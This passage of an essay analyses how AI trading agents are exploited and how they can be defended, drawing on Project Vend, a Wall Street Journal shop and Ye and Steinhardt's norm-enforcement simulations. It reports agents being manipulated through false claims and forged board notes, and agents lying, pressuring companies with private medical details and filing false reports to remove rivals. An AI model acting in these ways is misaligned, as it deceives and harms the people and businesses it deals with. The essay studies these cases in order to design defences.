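Buyers also bargained less hard when they had a large budget. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest, although the instructions always asked for the lowest possible price. Buyers apparently treated the budget as a sign of how much it was acceptable to spend.

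When budgets were tight, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while most of the other models did so in less than 3%. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900.

These models are old, and current ones probably keep to a budget more reliably. But a weaker agent's disadvantage depends on the gap in ability between the two sides, which may not shrink as both improve.

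### Claims that nobody checks

A norm-follower's price can depend on who the buyer is or what happened last time, so a buyer can gain by lying about either. If neighbours get 10% off a $90 desk, anyone who passes as a neighbour saves $9.

A version of Claude showed this weakness in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), where it ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It had a stated goal, because Anthropic had told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Customers still talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost everyone who got its 25% staff discount was staff, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.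 Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests.

Newer models ran the shop in the second phase and did better at ordinary business, but they still accepted what people told them. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, the shopkeeper accepted one employee's unsupported claim that an entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". It then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff called Mihir had won the job.

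Journalists at the Wall Street Journal went further with a shop of their own. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they twice persuaded the agent to cut every price to zero. They first changed its idea of its own role by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots". They then changed its idea of who was in charge by showing it forged notes from a board meeting that suspended its supervisor's authority. The shop gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and finished more than $1,000 in debt.

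AI agents use similar tactics when a fixed rule blocks their goal. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a Vals AI test in which six assistant models sought a refund after the 28-day deadline for claiming it had passed. Gemini lied to a bank, Grok 4.7 sent 50 messages to politicians' offices, and one assistant told five companies about a private family illness to pressure them. Staff who sometimes make exceptions for hardship would struggle to tell such an agent from an honest customer.

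The natural defence is a norm of checking claims against evidence. A dealer can ask a self-declared neighbour for an address, look up earlier prices in the shop's records, and confirm any change of authority with someone it already knows. Anthropic found that making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, was among its most effective changes. But it introduced newer models and better tools in the same period, so the procedures' own contribution is uncertain. The AI chief executive, which set sales targets, helped much less. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

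### Keeping the letter of a rule

The chief executive was supposed to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does.

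A goal-directed buyer can look for such gaps. Suppose a neighbour buys ten desks at the discounted price of $81 and sells them to strangers for $89 each. The neighbour makes $80 without breaking any rule. A dealer who considers what the discount is for, or what the owner would have agreed to, will sell the neighbour one desk and refuse the other nine.

A dealer who interprets rules generously, according to their purpose, can be exploited by buyers with a persuasive story, because purposes are easier to argue about than wording. The journalists tried this when they appealed to the shop's "roots". Applying the rules rigidly instead lets buyers exploit gaps in them. A simple cap, such as one discounted desk per household, avoids both problems in routine cases, and the dealer can refer unusual requests to the owner.

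### Cooperating with cooperators

Some exploitation happens after the parties have agreed. When the desk and the $80 travel separately by post, a seller who always ships gains $20 from an honest buyer and loses $60 to one who keeps the money. If half of all buyers are dishonest, the seller loses $20 a sale on average.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent should be disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, and with nobody else. Gauthier called such an agent a constrained maximiser. Its opposite, the straightforward maximiser, breaks an agreement whenever doing so is to its advantage. The constrained maximiser gives up the benefits of cheating but gains partners who would refuse to deal with a known cheat.

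Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well agents can tell cooperators from cheats. Suppose half of the buyers are conditional cooperators and half are cheats. Two cooperators recognise each other 90% of the time, and otherwise neither sends anything. A cooperator mistakes a cheat for another cooperator 10% of the time. A conditionally cooperating seller then averages 0.5 × 0.9 × $20 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $60 = $6 a sale. A seller who always cheats gets $80 from each cooperating buyer it fools, so it averages 0.5 × 0.1 × $80 = $4. If cooperators mistake cheats for cooperators 20% of the time, the cooperating seller's average falls to $3 and the cheating seller's rises to $8.

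One objection is that a clever maximiser would pretend to be a cooperator, since the benefits come from looking like one. This problem remains for a norm-follower, who still has to tell cooperators from imitators. Another objection is that even a sincere cooperator has a reason to keep the desk once the buyer's money arrives. This has much less force against a norm-follower, who needs no further reason to keep a promise.

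### Punishing those who look away

One dealer's refusal won't stop a cheat who can move on to the next shop. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation to study when a whole group will punish. Under Axelrod's definition, as Mintz-Woo (2010) presents it, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see doing otherwise, so a norm can be stronger or weaker.

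Each of Axelrod's agents has a level of boldness, which determines how much risk of being seen it will accept when it cheats, and a level of vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes cheating it sees. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. When an agent punishes a cheater, the cheater loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Agents with high scores have more successors in the next generation, and a few successors have their boldness or vengefulness changed at random.

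An agent that leaves punishment to others saves 2 points each time and still benefits from their efforts, so vengefulness can decline until cheating becomes safe. Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees cheating and does nothing. If this punishment also takes away 9 points, an agent that ignores cheating to save 2 points gains on average only if its chance of being punished is below 2/9, or about 22%.

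Matthews (2015) rebuilt the model in *Evolution of Norms* and found that cheating usually declined even without the metanorm, although some runs ended with everyone cheating. With the metanorm, the agents became highly vengeful more quickly and more predictably. In other simulations, metanorms failed when one group had more power than another, unless the agents had a more elaborate system of sanctions.

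Among furniture traders, a metanorm would mean refusing to deal with anyone who still buys from a known cheat. Norm-followers can do this without working out what they gain from it. But the metanorm also makes mistakes more harmful, because traders who doubt an accusation have to join the boycott or be boycotted themselves. One false accusation could therefore ruin an honest dealer.

### What harmless rules reveal

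Before dealing with strangers, it helps to know whether the people around them would punish a cheat. Serious cheating may be too rare to provide much evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that rules that are harmless to break can provide that evidence. They call a rule silly if breaking it does no direct material harm, though the rule may mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

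One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season, they carried 402 arrows on nine hunting trips and used nine of the arrows. One man made extra-long arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

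In the simulation, agents in groups of 100 meet in pairs, one a potential victim and the other a bystander. If an important rule is at stake, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If a silly rule is at stake, the victim's score doesn't change, but the victim still learns which type the bystander is. Silly rules add encounters without replacing any important ones. Agents can leave the group permanently and score 0 from then on, so, ignoring any other losses, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers.

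In one scenario, 60% of members are punishers. Agents estimate this correctly, but something has shaken their confidence, so they give the estimate only as much weight as two observations. If the next bystander isn't a punisher, an agent's estimate drops to 40%, which is too low for staying to be worthwhile. If the agent had given its estimate the weight of 50 observations, it would have dropped only to 59%. Silly rules let shaken agents gather more observations before they have much to lose.

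About 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members, when 90% of encounters involved silly rules and members lost little by signalling that they were punishers. Groups with fewer silly rules fared worse. When only 40% of members actually were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

The signal must take few points from the agents that send it. An agent is the victim in half of its encounters, so when 60% of members are punishers, an important encounter is worth an average of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 points to it. If there are nine silly encounters for each important one and the signal takes 0.02 points per encounter, a punisher gives up 0.2 points to gain that 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when the signal took this many points, even confident groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

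The model also assumes that anyone who enforces silly rules will enforce important ones. Real traders might scold a colleague for a missing apron but say nothing when a powerful dealer fails to deliver. A goal-directed newcomer could loudly enforce the dress code to gain their trust.

### False accusations among AI agents

The furniture traders' boycott depends on accurate accusations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when some AI agents use accusations to harm others. In their three simulations, marketing agents competed for votes on social media, chatbots competed for users, and fishing companies shared a lake. Each simulation had norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Agents could report one another, and under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent and ended its rewards.

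Half of the agents in each run were misaligned. Some used a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others were told to win at all costs, sometimes with hints or outright instructions to abuse the reporting system.

The agents trained on bad data broke more norms than the good agents. On social media and in the chatbot market, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

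In the fishery, by contrast, most of their reports were accurate. This suggests that the agents chose their targets strategically, because an agent competing for votes benefits from removing any rival, while an agent sharing a lake benefits most from removing the companies that overfish. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

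Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports more carefully. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone. False reporters still risked nothing, so another version removed the accuser if the check did not support the report. That deterred abuse but also removed honest agents who had made a mistake.

Their better systems estimate how reliable each reporter is. A reporter with *v* reports that passed the check and *f* that failed has a reliability of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), which starts at 2/3. The platform adds up the reliability of everyone who has reported an agent and checks that agent when the total reaches 2/3, so a newcomer's report alone is enough to trigger a check. After one false report, the newcomer's reliability falls to 1/2, and its next report triggers a check only if someone else reports the same agent.

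A patient liar can exploit this by mixing true and false reports. After ten of each, its reliability is 12/23, or about 0.52. The strongest system therefore makes each false report count for more than the last. If the first false report counts as three, the second as six, and so on, the same liar's reliability is 12/178, or about 0.07.

The table shows how well each system removed bad agents without removing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than chance. The first three columns of scores are for agents trained on bad data, and the last is the lowest score in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent:

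| How the platform treats reports | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checks each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also removes false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Estimates reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Adds escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Reliability estimates with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false accusers worked best when prompts explicitly told the bad agents to abuse the system, with a score as high as 6.83. But it did worse than chance in the chatbot market against agents trained on bad data. A platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would do better with the escalating penalties.

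The results depend on a checker that the bad agents never attacked directly, though a sophisticated agent might try. The simulations also had a fixed population. On a real platform, an agent with a ruined reputation might return under a new name with its reliability back at 2/3.

### Whether the defences amount to a goal

A dealer with a firm limit, a list of known cheats and a habit of checking stories may look like an agent that wants to make money. We can test this by looking at what it does when a defence costs more than it saves. Suppose a known cheat offers $95 in cash for the desk, fraud is impossible, and nobody will ever hear of the sale. A dealer that avoids cheats only to protect its profits will accept, but one that avoids them because that is what honest dealers do will refuse, even if the next customer will pay only $80.

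A price limit isn't an objective, since it gives the seller no reason to prefer $95 to $75. A rule to cooperate with cooperators doesn't commit the seller to getting as much as possible from them.

A goal can enter through the choice of settings. Someone has to decide whether an offer counts as insulting below $55 or below $70, and will probably choose the threshold that loses less money. If the designer does this before the agent starts work, the goal is the designer's, and the agent just has a rule. If the agent adjusts the threshold after every sale to increase its takings, it has a goal of its own, and the threshold is a means to it.

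Exploiters invent new tricks, so a norm-follower has to revise its settings over time. To do this, it has to recognise when something has gone wrong, but it doesn't need to rank every possible outcome. It can investigate whenever it has paid more than the list price or acted on a claim that turned out to be false. Other defences can operate outside the agent. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the platform keeps the reliability scores, and an agent can benefit from them without having a goal of its own.

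A goal alone is not much of a defence against exploitation. The AI shopkeeper in Project Vend gave away stock even though it had been told to make a profit.

### When a reputation for following norms pays

A purely goal-directed agent loses some deals because other people can predict that it will cheat when it gains by cheating. Suppose the desk's buyer must pay $80 before the seller ships. The buyer gains $20 if the desk arrives and loses $80 if it doesn't, so paying is worthwhile only if the chance of delivery is above 80%. If the buyer has only the seller's character to rely on, a seller known to ship whatever it has sold will make the sale and gain $20, while one known to care only about money won't make the sale.

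The same reputation can attract exploiters. It tends to help an agent when the norm fixes what the agent will do regardless of what the other side says, as with shipping sold goods, refusing offers below $70 or boycotting cheats. But it tends to hurt when the other side can choose the facts the norm applies to, as with splitting the difference or giving a discount to anyone who claims to be a neighbour.

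When both sides have a reputation for firmness, they can fail to reach an agreement. If a seller is known for refusing anything below $70 and the buyer is equally well known for never opening above $50, the seller will lose the sale. Similarly, two agents that cannot be exploited may book different concerts.

People also have reason to fake a valuable reputation, so a reputation helps most when it is hard to fake. A newcomer can't quickly match a dealer's thirty years of kept promises. A newly started AI agent has no record of its own, but others may judge it by how copies of the same model have behaved. This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because the new agent may have different instructions.
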